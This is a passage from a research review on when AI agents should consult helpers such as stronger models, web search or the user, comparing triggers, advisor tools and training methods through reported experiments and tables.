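VoS, including the versions that go back after the run, improved on no help in all 12 settings, by an average of 7.8 points. It beat the best earlier trigger in 11 of them, by an average of 2.9 points. Most of that lead came from going back, since the average lead during the run was 1.2 points.

The earlier triggers included DIAL, ReDAct and AUQ, which fires when the agent's own confidence is low. The researchers rebuilt only the trigger from each system, so the table compares ways of choosing when to help, not the original systems. DIAL, for example, ran without its lookahead, which would have needed AppWorld's hidden tests.

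Part of the gain came from running the agent again, since some results changed even when the researchers restarted runs from the same steps without any message. After subtracting this effect, VoS's gain during the run fell from 8.1 to 4.9 points for Gemma on ALFWorld, and from 1.1 points to about zero for Qwen on AppWorld.

Training on the measured effect of help, rather than to predict failure, also made less difference when the monitor had to decide during the run. With Gemma on AppWorld, the standard version of VoS completed 73.6% of tasks, and a version trained to predict failure completed 72.5%. The gap was larger when the monitor could go back and choose among all the steps, at 73.4% against 69.3%. Intervention data gave a much smaller advantage here than Zhang and colleagues found, perhaps because their expert could rescue many runs completely and their trigger could also quit.

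The choice of helper made at least as much difference as the trigger. These are the gains over no help, in points, when the researchers trained a separate monitor for each form of help and used it during Gemma's runs:

| Form of help | AppWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-based guidance | 4.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Stronger model | 1.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Critic | 0.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Reflection | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

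The stronger model chose only one action, while the notes on past mistakes stayed available until the end, which may explain part of the difference. The same kind of help can improve one agent's results and worsen another's. Switching AUQ from reflection to memory-based guidance on AppWorld raised its result from 69.2% to 71.9% with Gemma but lowered it from 65.1% to 62.4% with Qwen.

Setting up VoS takes a lot of computation because the developer has to rerun the agent from every step for each combination of agent, task type and helper. The developer also needs the agent's token probabilities. Both agents were open models of moderate size, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

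### Help that brings new information

Most of the help in these studies uses information the agent already has. DIAL uses more computation with the same model, and *The Intervention Paradox* tests warnings and retries, so neither measures the value of outside information, such as a search result or an answer from a colleague. The critic in *From Uncertainty to Action* comes closer because it can look up data in the simulated apps, but it mainly checks work the agent has already done.

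When an agent is missing evidence, it is reasonable to infer that a search would help and more thinking would not, though DIAL's experiments don't test this. DIAL's results therefore don't imply that such an agent should avoid seeking help. If the research assistant doesn't know a competitor's current price, comparing five guesses won't reveal it, but one web page might. High entropy could then be a reason to search instead of spending more computation.

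Data on web search fit this inference. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) asked models 783 factual questions with and without their built-in search tools. All the answers predated the models' training cutoffs. On the questions where GPT-5-mini chose to search, it had given 363 wrong answers and 244 right ones without search. Searching corrected 246 of the wrong answers and made 26 of the right ones wrong. For Claude Haiku 4.5, searching corrected 295 of 438 wrong answers and made 33 of 243 right ones wrong.

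The recovery and disruption formula puts these results on the same scale as the ALFWorld pilot and the Wikipedia search that Dong and colleagues tested with Qwen3 32B:

| Help | Failure rate alone | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and retries, Qwen3 8B | 89% | 12% | 56% | 82% |
| Wikipedia passages, Qwen3 32B | 32% | 29% | 23% | 44% |
| Web search, GPT-5-mini | 60% | 68% | 11% | 14% |
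| Web search, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% | 67% | 14% | 17% |

With a break-even rate of 14%, even a crude trigger will do well, because search helps unless the model is already right more than 86% of the time. The Wikipedia search had a break-even rate above the model's failure rate, so using it on every question made results worse. The rows come from different tasks, and the web search figures cover only questions that the models chose to look up, so the table doesn't prove that search is generally better than a retry. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) also found that search usually improved answers when agents chose to use it, although the size and direction of the effect varied with the model and the measure of quality.

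Search can make a model's confidence a less reliable signal of when it needs further help. In Kale's test, GPT-5-mini's calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.27 when search was available, because the model became overconfident. If a developer set a confidence threshold without search and then used it with search to decide when to ask a stronger model or a person, the agent would ask too rarely.

Information also has to reach the agent's context before it can help. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave two search agents questions that the agents had previously answered wrongly. Putting the decisive passage into the context raised accuracy by 51.0 percentage points for Qwen3.5 35B and 22.4 points for Nemotron 3 Nano, compared with an irrelevant passage. Placing the right page at the top of the search results was much less dependable, because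 the agents often didn't open it. In a separate test, showing 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of cases in which the right document appeared by 8.6 points, but accuracy hardly changed.

A model can also stick to an earlier wrong answer despite good evidence. In a test without search tools, Pagadala and colleagues supplied passages that contained the right answer. Nemotron's accuracy was 16.1 points lower when the conversation already included its own confidently stated wrong answer. A system that drafts an answer before searching could reduce this risk by leaving the draft out of the context when it gives the model the search results.

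Some agents also fail to stop searching. Even with the decisive passage in its context, Nemotron kept searching until it ran out of attempts, and gave no answer, in 19 of 51 runs. A developer who adds a search trigger to such an agent may also need a rule that makes it stop searching and answer.

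## Should the model or an outside rule decide when to consult?

Products usually offer help as a tool and let the model decide when to call it. This is the simplest arrangement, and it can work well on long coding tasks. But models often misjudge when help is worth requesting. In most direct comparisons so far, an outside rule got better results or needed fewer calls, even when the rule was very crude.

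### Anthropic's advisor tool

The advisor tool, which lets a weaker model consult a stronger one mid-task, is a typical example of a model deciding when to consult. The weaker model controls only the timing, because the server ignores anything it writes in the call and forwards the transcript, the developer's instructions and the tool definitions. The weaker model receives the advice but not the advisor's reasoning. When Claude Opus 5.5 is the advisor, the developer receives the advice encrypted, so they can't read it to judge whether the call was useful.

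For coding tasks, Anthropic suggests a prompt that leads to about two or three calls per task. It tells the model to consult the advisor:

- before it commits to an approach, but after it has looked at the relevant files
- when errors keep recurring or the results don't fit
- when it is considering a change of approach
- when it believes the task is complete, after saving the work in case the session ends during the call

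Anthropic describes the timing of calls in Claude Code, its coding agent, as "model-driven rather than rule-based" and offers no setting to cap or force them. Developers who build their own agents can limit the calls per turn, though there is no limit by default. Once the model reaches the limit, further calls return an error and it continues without help. Developers can also force a call on a particular request, but several of the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, reject that setting, so developers using them have to rely on instructions in the prompt.

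When Anthropic launched the tool in April 2026, it reported that advice from Opus 4.6 raised Haiku 4.5's score on BrowseComp from 19.7% to 41.2%. Sonnet 4.6 gained 2.7 percentage points on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming tasks in nine languages, and its cost per task fell by 11.9%. However, the two Sonnet setups also differed in other ways. Sonnet used extended reasoning only without the advisor, which probably explains some of the saving, and had the suggested prompt only with the advisor. The launch figures include no comparison with calls at fixed or random moments, so they show that access to an advisor helps but are little evidence of how well the model times its calls.

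Anthropic's later tests of prompts say more about timing. The company tried a reminder before the second turn if the model had not yet called the advisor, and a stricter prompt that requires a call before the first change to a file:

| Prompt | Weaker model and task | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Haiku 4.5 | about +7 |
| Reminder | Sonnet | no measurable effect |
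| Reminder | Opus | slightly negative |
| Required call | Haiku 4.5, coding | about +7.5 |
| Required call | Haiku 4.5, web research | about −4 |
| Required call | Opus, tasks where it called too rarely | +7 to +10 |
| Required call | Opus, mixed tasks | about 0 |

The least capable model gained the most from the reminder. Requiring a call helped on the tasks the requirement was written for, but it had no effect or hurt results on other tasks, partly because Opus then consulted the advisor when no planning was needed.

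### Asking when it can only lose points

You and colleagues tested the decision in a much simpler setting. They gave seven open models multiple-choice questions with four answers and a fifth option to consult an expert. The prompt included the expert's accuracy and the points deducted for asking. A correct answer earned 1 point, whether it came from the model or the expert, and a wrong one earned 0. They gave each model the same 2,291 questions under 54 combinations of expert accuracy (60%, 80% or 95%), fixed penalty for asking (0 to 0.2 points) and penalty for waiting (0 to 1.5 points).

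At the highest waiting penalty, asking the expert earns at most −0.5 points and answering directly earns at least 0, so asking is a mistake however unsure the model is and however good the expert is. The models still asked in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials.

The researchers also compared the models with the expected-score rule, using each model's calibrated confidence. The table shows changes in how often the models asked, in percentage points:

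| Change in the terms | Expected-score rule | Actual models |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting cost rises from 0 to 0.1 points | −10.1 to −15.6 | −0.6 to +14.4 |
| Expert's accuracy rises from 60% to 95%, with free help | +42.0 to +72.4 | −4.3 to +5.6 |

Four of the seven models asked for help at least 12 percentage points more often once it had a small price. With no waiting cost, the models asked on 38% to 98% of the questions where they were least confident and on 0% to 52% of those where they were most confident. They therefore responded to the risk of failure, but hardly to the quality or price of the help, which determine its value.

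Part of the problem is that the models combine numbers poorly. All seven could pick the larger of two numbers almost perfectly, but when given an accuracy for each source and a cost, they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time (guessing would give 50%). When the prompt stated both actions' expected scores, they chose correctly 83.4% to 99.7% of the time. But adding such scores to real questions made the models worse at answering them. In one setting, the accuracy of three models' own answers fell by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points. Developers are probably better off doing the calculation outside the model.

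The wording of the offer also affected how often models asked for help. In a version with no points at stake, telling the models that the expert replies after 0 seconds made five of the seven ask more often, by up to 23 percentage points.

A wider test covered 46 models from nine developers, including commercial ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol. At the highest waiting cost, 28 of them clearly asked on more than 5% of questions, and 16 on more than half, so the mistake is common but not universal. The seven main models ran with reasoning turned off, and the researchers read each decision from the first token of the reply. A model that can work through the calculation before choosing might do better. The researchers had also picked those seven partly because they asked on some questions but not all when an 80% accurate expert was free.

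The researchers fine-tuned three of the models with three different objectives and measured regret, this time in expected points per question. On new questions with similar terms, regret fell from 0.10–0.13 points to 0.02–0.04, a reduction of 59% to 87%. The accuracy of the models' own answers changed by no more than 1 percentage point.

But the trained models became less consistent. Consulting an expert who is right 90% of the time for a 0.2-point penalty is worth as much as consulting one who is right 80% of the time for a 0.1-point penalty. When You and colleagues offered groups of three such equivalent options, the trained models made differing decisions in 11% to 31% of groups, compared with 5% to 10% before training. Some of the earlier consistency probably came from ignoring the accuracy and penalty, since a model that does so will treat all the options alike. When waiting penalties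 were higher than those used in training, two of the trained models lost fewer points than before training, but SmolLM3 3B lost more. Other training methods, which reward good decisions over whole tasks, may do better.

### A rule that doesn't read the question

You and colleagues then took the decision away from the model. Eight small models answered 2,000 trivia questions, with a larger model, Qwen3 32B, as the expert. It had been right on 64% of a separate set of questions. The researchers stored every answer from both sources, so that only the choice between them could differ. Their outside rule was the expected-score rule, applied by a program. If waiting cost w points, it used the expert's answer when

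calibrated confidence < 0.64 − w

This earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices, averaged over 18 combinations of price and wording. A correct answer is worth 1 point, so the gain is large.

The researchers also tried a cruder rule that replaced the confidence in each answer with the model's average accuracy on earlier questions. Because that average doesn't depend on the current question, the rule either always asks or never asks for a given deduction. Suppose the research assistant is right on half of such questions, so it earns an average of 0.50 points by answering alone. Asking an expert who is right 64% of the time earns 0.54 points if asking deducts 0.10, so the assistant should always ask. If asking deducts 0.20, it earns 0.44 points, so the assistant should never ask. The crude rule gained 0.185 to 0.276 points over the models' own choices, as much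 as the rule based on confidence or slightly more.

Most of the available gain therefore came from knowing two averages and a price. A developer can measure both averages in an afternoon with a few hundred graded questions, and doesn't need a confidence score. A more elaborate trigger should have to beat a rule based on these averages, because a trigger that only improves on the model's own choices may do no better than that rule.

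The test gave confidence in individual answers little chance to matter, so it doesn't show that such confidence is useless. When the penalty for waiting is 0.8 points or more, no level of confidence justifies asking. In other conditions, the penalty for answering alone was so high that asking was always better. By this reckoning, the penalties alone determined the decision in at least seven of the 18 conditions. The confidence signal was also weak, since it came from the models' stated ratings on a scale of 0 to 9, and one model's calibrated confidence was the same for every question. Where the penalty is moderate and the score ranks answers well, choosing question by question can still help, as it did for ReDAct's handovers.

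### Searching too much and too little

Web search tools usually come without a stated price or accuracy, so the model has to judge both whether it needs to search and how much searching is likely to help. In their experiment with 500 descriptions, Wu and colleagues also asked the models whether they knew enough to answer, without mentioning search. They then compared each model's replies with whether it searched when search was available and whether searching would have improved its description.

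Whether a model said it needed help, whether it searched and whether searching helped often did not match, and the mismatch varied by model. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had said it needed help. Llama 3.2 3B searched regardless of what it had said. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after saying it needed no help, and it both overestimated and underestimated its need. It searched on 32% of the items without raising its average score.

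A hidden-state probe predicted need more accurately than the models' own statements did in most cases. Wu and colleagues let this probe decide when to search. The table shows average scores, with the share of items searched in parentheses:

| Model | Always search | Model decides | Probe decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.76 (72%) |
| Qwen3 30B A3B | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.81 (70%) |
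| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.81 (68%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.79 (73%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.79 (89%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.69 (89%) |

The probe never beat searching every time, but it scored nearly as well with up to a third fewer searches. It also helped with models like Mistral, which don't search at all when left to decide. With a calculator, the probe could lower accuracy. On word problems with large numbers, Mistral solved 51% when it decided for itself and 43% with the probe, which sent it to a tool that it used badly.

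When searches were limited to 40% of the items, the probe scored 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the model's own choices for five of the six models and tied with them for GPT-OSS-120B. The comparison favored the probe, though, because it ranked all the items by need, while the researchers kept the model's own searches in order of arrival until the budget ran out.

Some questions have no answer to find. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on about 1,200 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of these concern the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some are ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). The right response is to say so or ask what the user meant. These are the averages:

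| | No search | Up to 10 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Unanswerable questions where the model held back | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Cost per correct response, in token equivalents | 382 | 765 |

Search improved results by 13.3 points on answerable questions and worsened them by 7.0 points on unanswerable ones. On these figures, it increases the total number of good responses unless more than about two thirds of the questions are unanswerable. But a confident answer to an impossible question may do more harm than an "I don't know". The cost per good response also doubled.

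The search results seem to cause much of the damage. When all the retrieved documents appeared to support an answer, the models declined to answer only 16% to 20% of the unanswerable questions. When all the documents indicated that there was no answer, the models declined 89% to 99%. Documents indicating no answer made up only 13% to 22% of those retrieved, presumably because people seldom write about what nobody knows. A model that searches again after finding nothing can therefore continue until it finds something misleading. With o4-mini, accuracy on answerable questions stopped rising at about seven searches, while its ability to decline unanswerable ones kept getting worse as the search limit rose to 19.

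Xie and colleagues found that telling models that declining is a valid response is a partial remedy. In six models, this instruction raised the share of unanswerable questions where the model held back from 50.2% to 60.2%. It also lowered the cost per good response by about 24%, but it reduced accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. All six models are now old, so current ones may need the instruction less.

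### ARIA: learning when to call an advisor

An outside rule can also control access to an advisor on long tasks. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) presents ARIA, a controller that sits between a cheap model and a stronger one. ARIA decides whether to consult the stronger model before each new instruction to the cheap one, whenever progress stalls, and just before the agent delivers its result.

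ARIA describes the situation with three facts: how far the task has come (four stages), whether the latest output contains an error, contains none or doesn't exist yet, and whether the advisor has already given advice. This makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible situations. For each one, ARIA keeps the average score that followed from consulting and from staying silent in the training runs. The score is

(1 if the task succeeds, otherwise 0) − price × number of calls from that point on

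Consulting at every opportunity would incur a penalty of about a tenth of the reward for solving a task. During training, ARIA sometimes chooses at random whether to consult, so that it gets results for both choices. After training, it always makes the choice with the higher average reward. Because its choices are judged only by the final outcome, ARIA can learn that an error message calls for advice at one stage but not at another.

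The table shows success rates and total costs on 40 to 50 test tasks per benchmark, with at most four calls per task:

| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Flash alone | With ARIA | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 18% ($11.5) | 48% ($22.1) | 62% ($45.9) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 21% ($9.8) | 35% ($24.9) | 51% ($61.0) |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 73% ($5.1) | 93% ($7.8) | 98% ($22.5) |

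On the programming tasks, ARIA closed 68% of the gap between the two models for 31% of the extra cost. Sowietzki and colleagues compared methods by subtracting the percentage of extra cost from the percentage of the gap closed, and ARIA scored highest on all three benchmarks. The other methods included letting a language model decide when to consult, consulting at moments based on Anthropic's recommendations, and consulting at random about as often as ARIA did.

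This is the most direct evidence that an outside rule can time an advisor's help better than a model can, but it comes from one pair of Gemini models. Anthropic wrote its recommendations for Claude models, which may have learned in training when to call the advisor, so the test provides little evidence about how well Claude times its calls.

### Limiting missed help

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, try to limit missed help, which occurs when an agent acts alone although help would have improved the result. A developer chooses what share of useful help the agent may miss, and the rule is designed to meet that target with as few calls for help as possible.

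Suppose that help would improve 200 of 1,000 answers, and the developer accepts missing 10% of these. The agent then has to ask for help on 180 of them. It can't know which they are, but it may be able to estimate the chance that help would improve each answer. Asking for help on 100 answers with a 50% chance would catch 50 of the 200 on average, compared with 5 if the chance were 5%. The agent therefore needs the fewest calls if it starts with the highest chance and works down until it has covered 180. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy always works this way, asking for help when the chance of improving the answer is above a threshold.

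The main difficulty is that an agent that acts alone never finds out whether help would have been useful. Their algorithm deals with this by sometimes asking anyway:

1. The agent drafts an answer, and a program estimates the chance that help would improve it.
2. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the agent gets help. If not, it still gets help with a small probability, such as 10%.
3. After each call, the program checks whether the answer with help is better than the draft.
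4. The program uses the result to adjust the threshold and, in most versions, to improve its estimates.

The threshold moves only when a call turns out to be useful. With a target of 20% missed cases, a 10% chance of exploratory calls and a step size of 0.015, a useful call above the threshold raises it by 0.003, while a useful exploratory call below the threshold lowers it by 0.105. The downward step is much larger partly because the agent explores only a tenth of the cases below the threshold, so each useful exploratory call represents about ten cases where a call would have been useful.

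Kiyani and colleagues tested this on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics, with three models per task. In each test, they measured the share of useful help that the model missed when it decided for itself, then set that share as the target for the outside rules. At that same error rate, a rule using a simple score computed from the text of the request needed fewer calls than the model's own choices in all 12 tests. A rule whose score also used the model's confidence needed fewer in 11. A rule using the model's raw confidence was unreliable and sometimes needed far more calls.

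The models (Qwen2.5 7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini) are well behind current ones. There is also a proof that the rule keeps the missed share near the target whatever questions arrive, but the guarantee is loose. With the settings above, it allows the missed share to exceed the target by about 74 percentage points after 1,000 cases where help would be useful, and by 6 points after about 100,000. In the experiments, the missed share settled near the target much sooner.

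A more practical problem is that the rule counts help that would spoil a correct answer the same as help that would change nothing. That is reasonable when the helper is a database or a laboratory test. But if the helper often turns successes into failures, the agent could meet its target for missed help and still get worse results.

### Weighing the advisor against the agent

BaRe-Mem is designed for unreliable helpers. Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, let a model consult six other models whose skills differ by subject. The system keeps a record of which sources were right on which kinds of question, including the model itself. It then estimates the model's accuracy with advice as

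Tρ + (1 − T)(κ − δ)

where T is the estimated reliability of the best advice, ρ is the model's accuracy when it has good advice, κ is its accuracy alone, and δ is how much bad advice lowers that accuracy. The model uses the advice if the result is at least κ.

If ρ is 0.9 and δ is 0.2, a model that is right 60% of the time alone should use advice that is at least 40% reliable. For a model that is right 80% of the time alone, the minimum rises to 67%. A more accurate model should therefore use a higher threshold for accepting advice, even when the advisors haven't changed.

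To test the rule, the researchers replaced a growing share of the advisors' answers with fluent but wrong ones. These are the results for Qwen3 14B on the harder group of tasks:

| Share of misleading advice | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without advice | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy when always using advice | 69.8% | 65.6% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 50.6% |
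| Accuracy with BaRe-Mem | 76.1% | 72.8% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| Questions where BaRe-Mem used advice | 90% | 83% | 76% | 61% | 21% |

A model that always used advice did slightly worse than it did alone when a quarter of the answers were misleading. BaRe-Mem stayed above the model's accuracy without advice throughout. Part of its advantage comes from a second feature, which reduces the model's attention to less reliable advisors. When Feng and colleagues kept this feature but forced the model to use advice every time, accuracy eventually fell below the level without advice.

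BaRe-Mem decides whether to accept advice after receiving it. It saves no money on advice, because it has to read the advisors' answers before it can estimate how reliable they are. It also needs access to the model's hidden states and a supply of checked answers, although about 170 checked answers were enough for a clear improvement.

### The case for leaving the choice to the model

A model that decides for itself when to consult can use everything in the conversation. ARIA's controller detects only whether an output contained an error message, and an agent can follow a hopeless plan for a long time without producing one. A model can also consult because the user needs an exact date for a legal filing, or because two sources disagree. It can also follow a direct instruction from the user, such as "check with the advisor before you continue".

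Relying on the model's own judgment also requires no separate monitor. ARIA learned from tasks with automatic scoring, Kiyani and colleagues' rule needs feedback on whether each call helped, and BaRe-Mem needs checked answers. Many firms have no such data for their own work, and collecting it for every new model and helper takes time.

Outside rules can also become outdated. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) argues that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these "grow stale" as models improve. In the company's tests of the advisor reminder, only the least capable model benefited, which fits this argument.

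But greater capability has not reliably produced better decisions about help. GPT-5.5 is far stronger than the other models that Wu and colleagues tested, yet its choice of searches brought no gain on average. More reasoning didn't fix over-searching either. When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, the cost per good response nearly tripled and the share of good responses fell slightly.

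Some relevant facts are also missing from the conversation. The research assistant can't tell from a question how often the firm's advisor is right about competitors, or what a minute of delay costs the firm. The firm can measure both and use the averages to decide which helpers to offer for each kind of work and how many calls to allow, then let the model decide when to call within those limits. The advisor tool already permits this division. A developer could include it for long coding tasks and leave it out for single factual questions, where Anthropic considers it a weak fit because there is nothing to plan.

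## Can a model be trained to ask at the right time?

Training can help an agent ask for help at the right time. In recent studies, trained models made fewer unneeded tool calls, consulted an advisor mainly on problems they were likely to get wrong, and noticed more of the gaps in users' instructions. Some of these gains carried over to new tasks, but most of the methods need retraining when the price of help changes.

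### Why timing is hard to teach

A training program can easily check whether an answer is right. Checking whether a request for help was necessary is harder, because a single run shows the result either with help or without it. If the research assistant searches for the chief executive's start date and answers correctly, it might have done so without searching. To judge whether help was needed, the developer has to run the agent with and without it, or use a substitute measure, such as how often the agent succeeds alone.

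The penalty for each call for help, r, is also hard to set. If success earns 1 point, help that raises the chance of success from 60% to 75% increases the expected reward only when r is below 0.15. With r = 0.30, the agent learns to ask very rarely. With r = 0.01, it asks even when help adds only two percentage points, and soon exceeds a budget of one call per task. The developer can't tell in advance which r will produce one call per task, and finding it by repeated training takes a lot of compute.

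Learning when to ask also depends on how good the agent's questions are. An agent that asks vague questions gets little help from an advisor, so training may teach it to stop asking before it has learned to ask well. *Learning to Ask* (Kim, Li and Lee, 2026) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem because the value of a call can't be measured until the agent writes good questions.

### SMART: examples that mark which steps need a tool

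Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, trained models on worked examples instead of using rewards. They collected more than 3,000 questions that combine easy and hard parts. For example, a question might ask about a company's long-serving chief executive, whom the model knows, and its newest product, which the model has to look up. GPT-4o split each question into steps, marked which steps needed a tool (code, web search or a question to the user), and wrote a reason for each decision. The researchers then fine-tuned five models to reproduce these solutions.

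The table compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after training, with tools available in both cases. The last two rows are datasets that the training didn't cover:

| Questions | Calls per question, before | After | Correct, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 1.93 | 0.88 | 51.0% | 54.8% |
| Facts that change | 2.05 | 1.05 | 56.0% | 67.0% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 2.53 | 0.76 | 83.2% | 83.4% |
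| New and obscure facts (MINTQA) | 4.03 | 1.06 | 16.5% | 29.9% |

Training reduced unneeded calls but didn't eliminate them. The untrained model solved 82.3% of the grade-school problems without any tool, so many of the remaining calls on those problems were probably unnecessary. One likely reason is that Qian and colleagues kept only questions that mixed steps needing a tool with steps that didn't, so every training example required at least one call.

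Models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters also learned from examples with the same marks, although the larger model can do more of the steps alone. This may partly explain why results varied. Mistral Small halved its calls on competition math, but its accuracy fell from 76.0% to 69.8%.

For vague requests, the training mainly improved the quality of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B made about 3.8 calls per request both before and after training, but the share of missing details it recovered rose from 55% to 81% in one category and from 26% to 67% in the other.

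### Finding the price that fits a budget

Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, found a way to search for the right price without retraining the agent each time. Their agent, a model with 3 billion parameters, followed ambiguous instructions in a simulated household. The help was a better-trained model of the same size, which chose the next action. The method has five steps:

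1. Run the agent on 1,000 training tasks, with help at random moments, and record which situations follow from each choice.
2. Train a scoring model to estimate the chance of eventual success from any point in a task.
3. Pick a price r. Using the recorded table and the scores, calculate in which situations asking is worthwhile and how many calls per task that implies.
4. Adjust r and repeat the calculation until the number of calls fits the budget.
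5. Fine-tune a separate model to copy the resulting decisions.

The third step is a form of tabular reinforcement learning, which works out the best choice for each situation in a table instead of training a neural network by trial and error. It takes minutes and needs no new calls for help. The agent should ask when

extra chance of success > r × extra calls

The count of extra calls includes later ones. Suppose asking for help now raises the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.55 but adds only 0.5 calls to the expected total, because it makes a later call less likely. Asking is worthwhile at r = 0.2, where the added penalty of 0.10 is smaller than the 0.15 gain in success, but not at r = 0.4, where the penalty is 0.20.

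These are the results on the harder of two types of task:

| Policy | Tasks solved | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 30.0% | 0 |
| Ask at random on 10% of steps | 47.5% | 1.1 |
| Ask when the predicted chance of success is low | 42.5% | 1.0 |
| Trained, high price | 47.5% | 0.4 |
| Trained, medium price | 62.5% | 1.0 |
| Trained, low price | 60.0% | 2.2 |
| Ask at every step | 67.5% | 7.8 |

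With one call per task, the trained policy did nearly as well as asking at every step. It solved six more tasks than random timing, but the test had only 40 tasks, so the lead may be partly luck. On the easier type of task, the policy solved 60.0% with 1.6 calls, while random timing solved 50.0% with 1.5 calls.

Asking for help whenever predicted success fell below a threshold worked no better here than asking at random times, although the same scores predicted well which whole tasks would fail. Min and colleagues found that control kept passing back and forth between the agent and its helper. Help briefly made the situation look easier, the agent took over and got into difficulty again, and the low score triggered another call.

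The researchers also tested which decisions the final model should copy. At the medium price, it solved 62.5% of test tasks when trained on every recorded situation, but 50% when trained only on those along the best route through each task. The second version also made about four times as many calls on the training tasks. Apparently, training only on well-timed requests doesn't prepare a model for tasks that go off course.

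### Choosing between a tool, a question, an answer and giving up

An agent often has more than two options. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose among answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user for missing information, and saying they can't help.

The first attempt used ordinary reinforcement learning, with rewards for the right choice. This raised accuracy slightly but made the model about as confident in its wrong choices as in its right ones. The overlap between the perplexities of right and wrong choices grew from 34.5% to 70.2%. A confidence trigger added to this model would have been much worse at separating wrong choices from right ones.

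Their own method, TRUST, multiplies the reward for the choice by a factor c that depends on confidence:

c = σ((average perplexity of wrong replies − average perplexity of right replies) / 0.1)

As before, σ gives a value between 0 and 1. If wrong replies to a request have an average perplexity of 1.3 and right ones 1.2, c is 0.73; if those values are swapped, c is 0.27. The right choice earns 3c points and most wrong ones earn c, in addition to points for the format and content of the reply. The model therefore earns the most when it chooses correctly and is less sure of wrong replies than of right ones.

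The table shows the results for Qwen3 4B. The training used only examples from When2Call, a benchmark of single decisions. BFCL-V4 and ToolSandbox are broader tests of tool use, including conversations with several turns:

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call, right choices | 69.4% | 72.5% | 80.8% |
| When2Call, unsupported tool calls | 41.5% | 5.7% | 17.8% |
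| When2Call, wrongly answered directly | 17.1% | 24.8% | 5.1% |
| BFCL-V4, overall score | 38.6 | 39.0 | 48.0 |
| ToolSandbox, overall score | 52.9 | 39.4 | 56.4 |

Ordinary training taught the model to avoid tools. On ToolSandbox, it got the best score on tasks with insufficient information, where avoiding them is right, but a much lower score overall. Testing it only on those tasks would have made the training look successful.

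TRUST transferred better, but unevenly. On BFCL-V4, its score on multi-turn tasks fell slightly after training, from 52.0 to 49.6, and its largest gain was in a category where the untrained model had done unusually badly. The reward doesn't penalize using tools or taking up the user's time. It also gives two thirds of the full credit for calling a tool when a direct answer was right, or for answering directly when a tool call was right, so it only weakly trains the choice that a search trigger has to make.

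### Questions that only the user can answer

When a request is ambiguous, searching can't settle what the user meant. If a user asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database without defining "quick", only the user can decide the cutoff time. A plausible definition from the web may only make the agent more confident in a wrong count.

For *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks and removed or obscured information that the agent needed. Each task has three to five such gaps, called blockers. About 42% are missing values, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictory instructions. The agent can't find the answers in the files or guess them from common practice, so it has to ask. In real work, the answer is sometimes in an old email or a company glossary, and an agent should look there before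 interrupting anyone.

The agent asks questions through a tool that simulates the user. The tool returns the answer if the question targets a blocker, and "irrelevant question" otherwise. Asking everything at the start doesn't work, because most blockers appear only during the task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

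The benchmark's measure, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of questions that target a blocker, with recall, the share of blockers that the agent resolves:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four blockers, and the agent asks five questions. Three are relevant, but two of these concern the same blocker, so the agent resolves only two blockers. Precision is 3/5, recall is 2/4, and Ask-F1 is 0.55. Indiscriminate asking lowers the score. An agent that resolves four of five blockers with 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has a recall of 80% but an Ask-F1 of about 0.15.

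An agent with a lower Ask-F1 can be better for the user, because an agent can't pass a task unless it resolves every blocker. With four blockers, an agent that asks three perfect questions scores 0.86 and fails. An agent that asks eight questions, four of them irrelevant, scores 0.67 and can still pass. Which agent is better depends on how much a question burdens the user compared with a failed task, and Ask-F1 accounts for neither.

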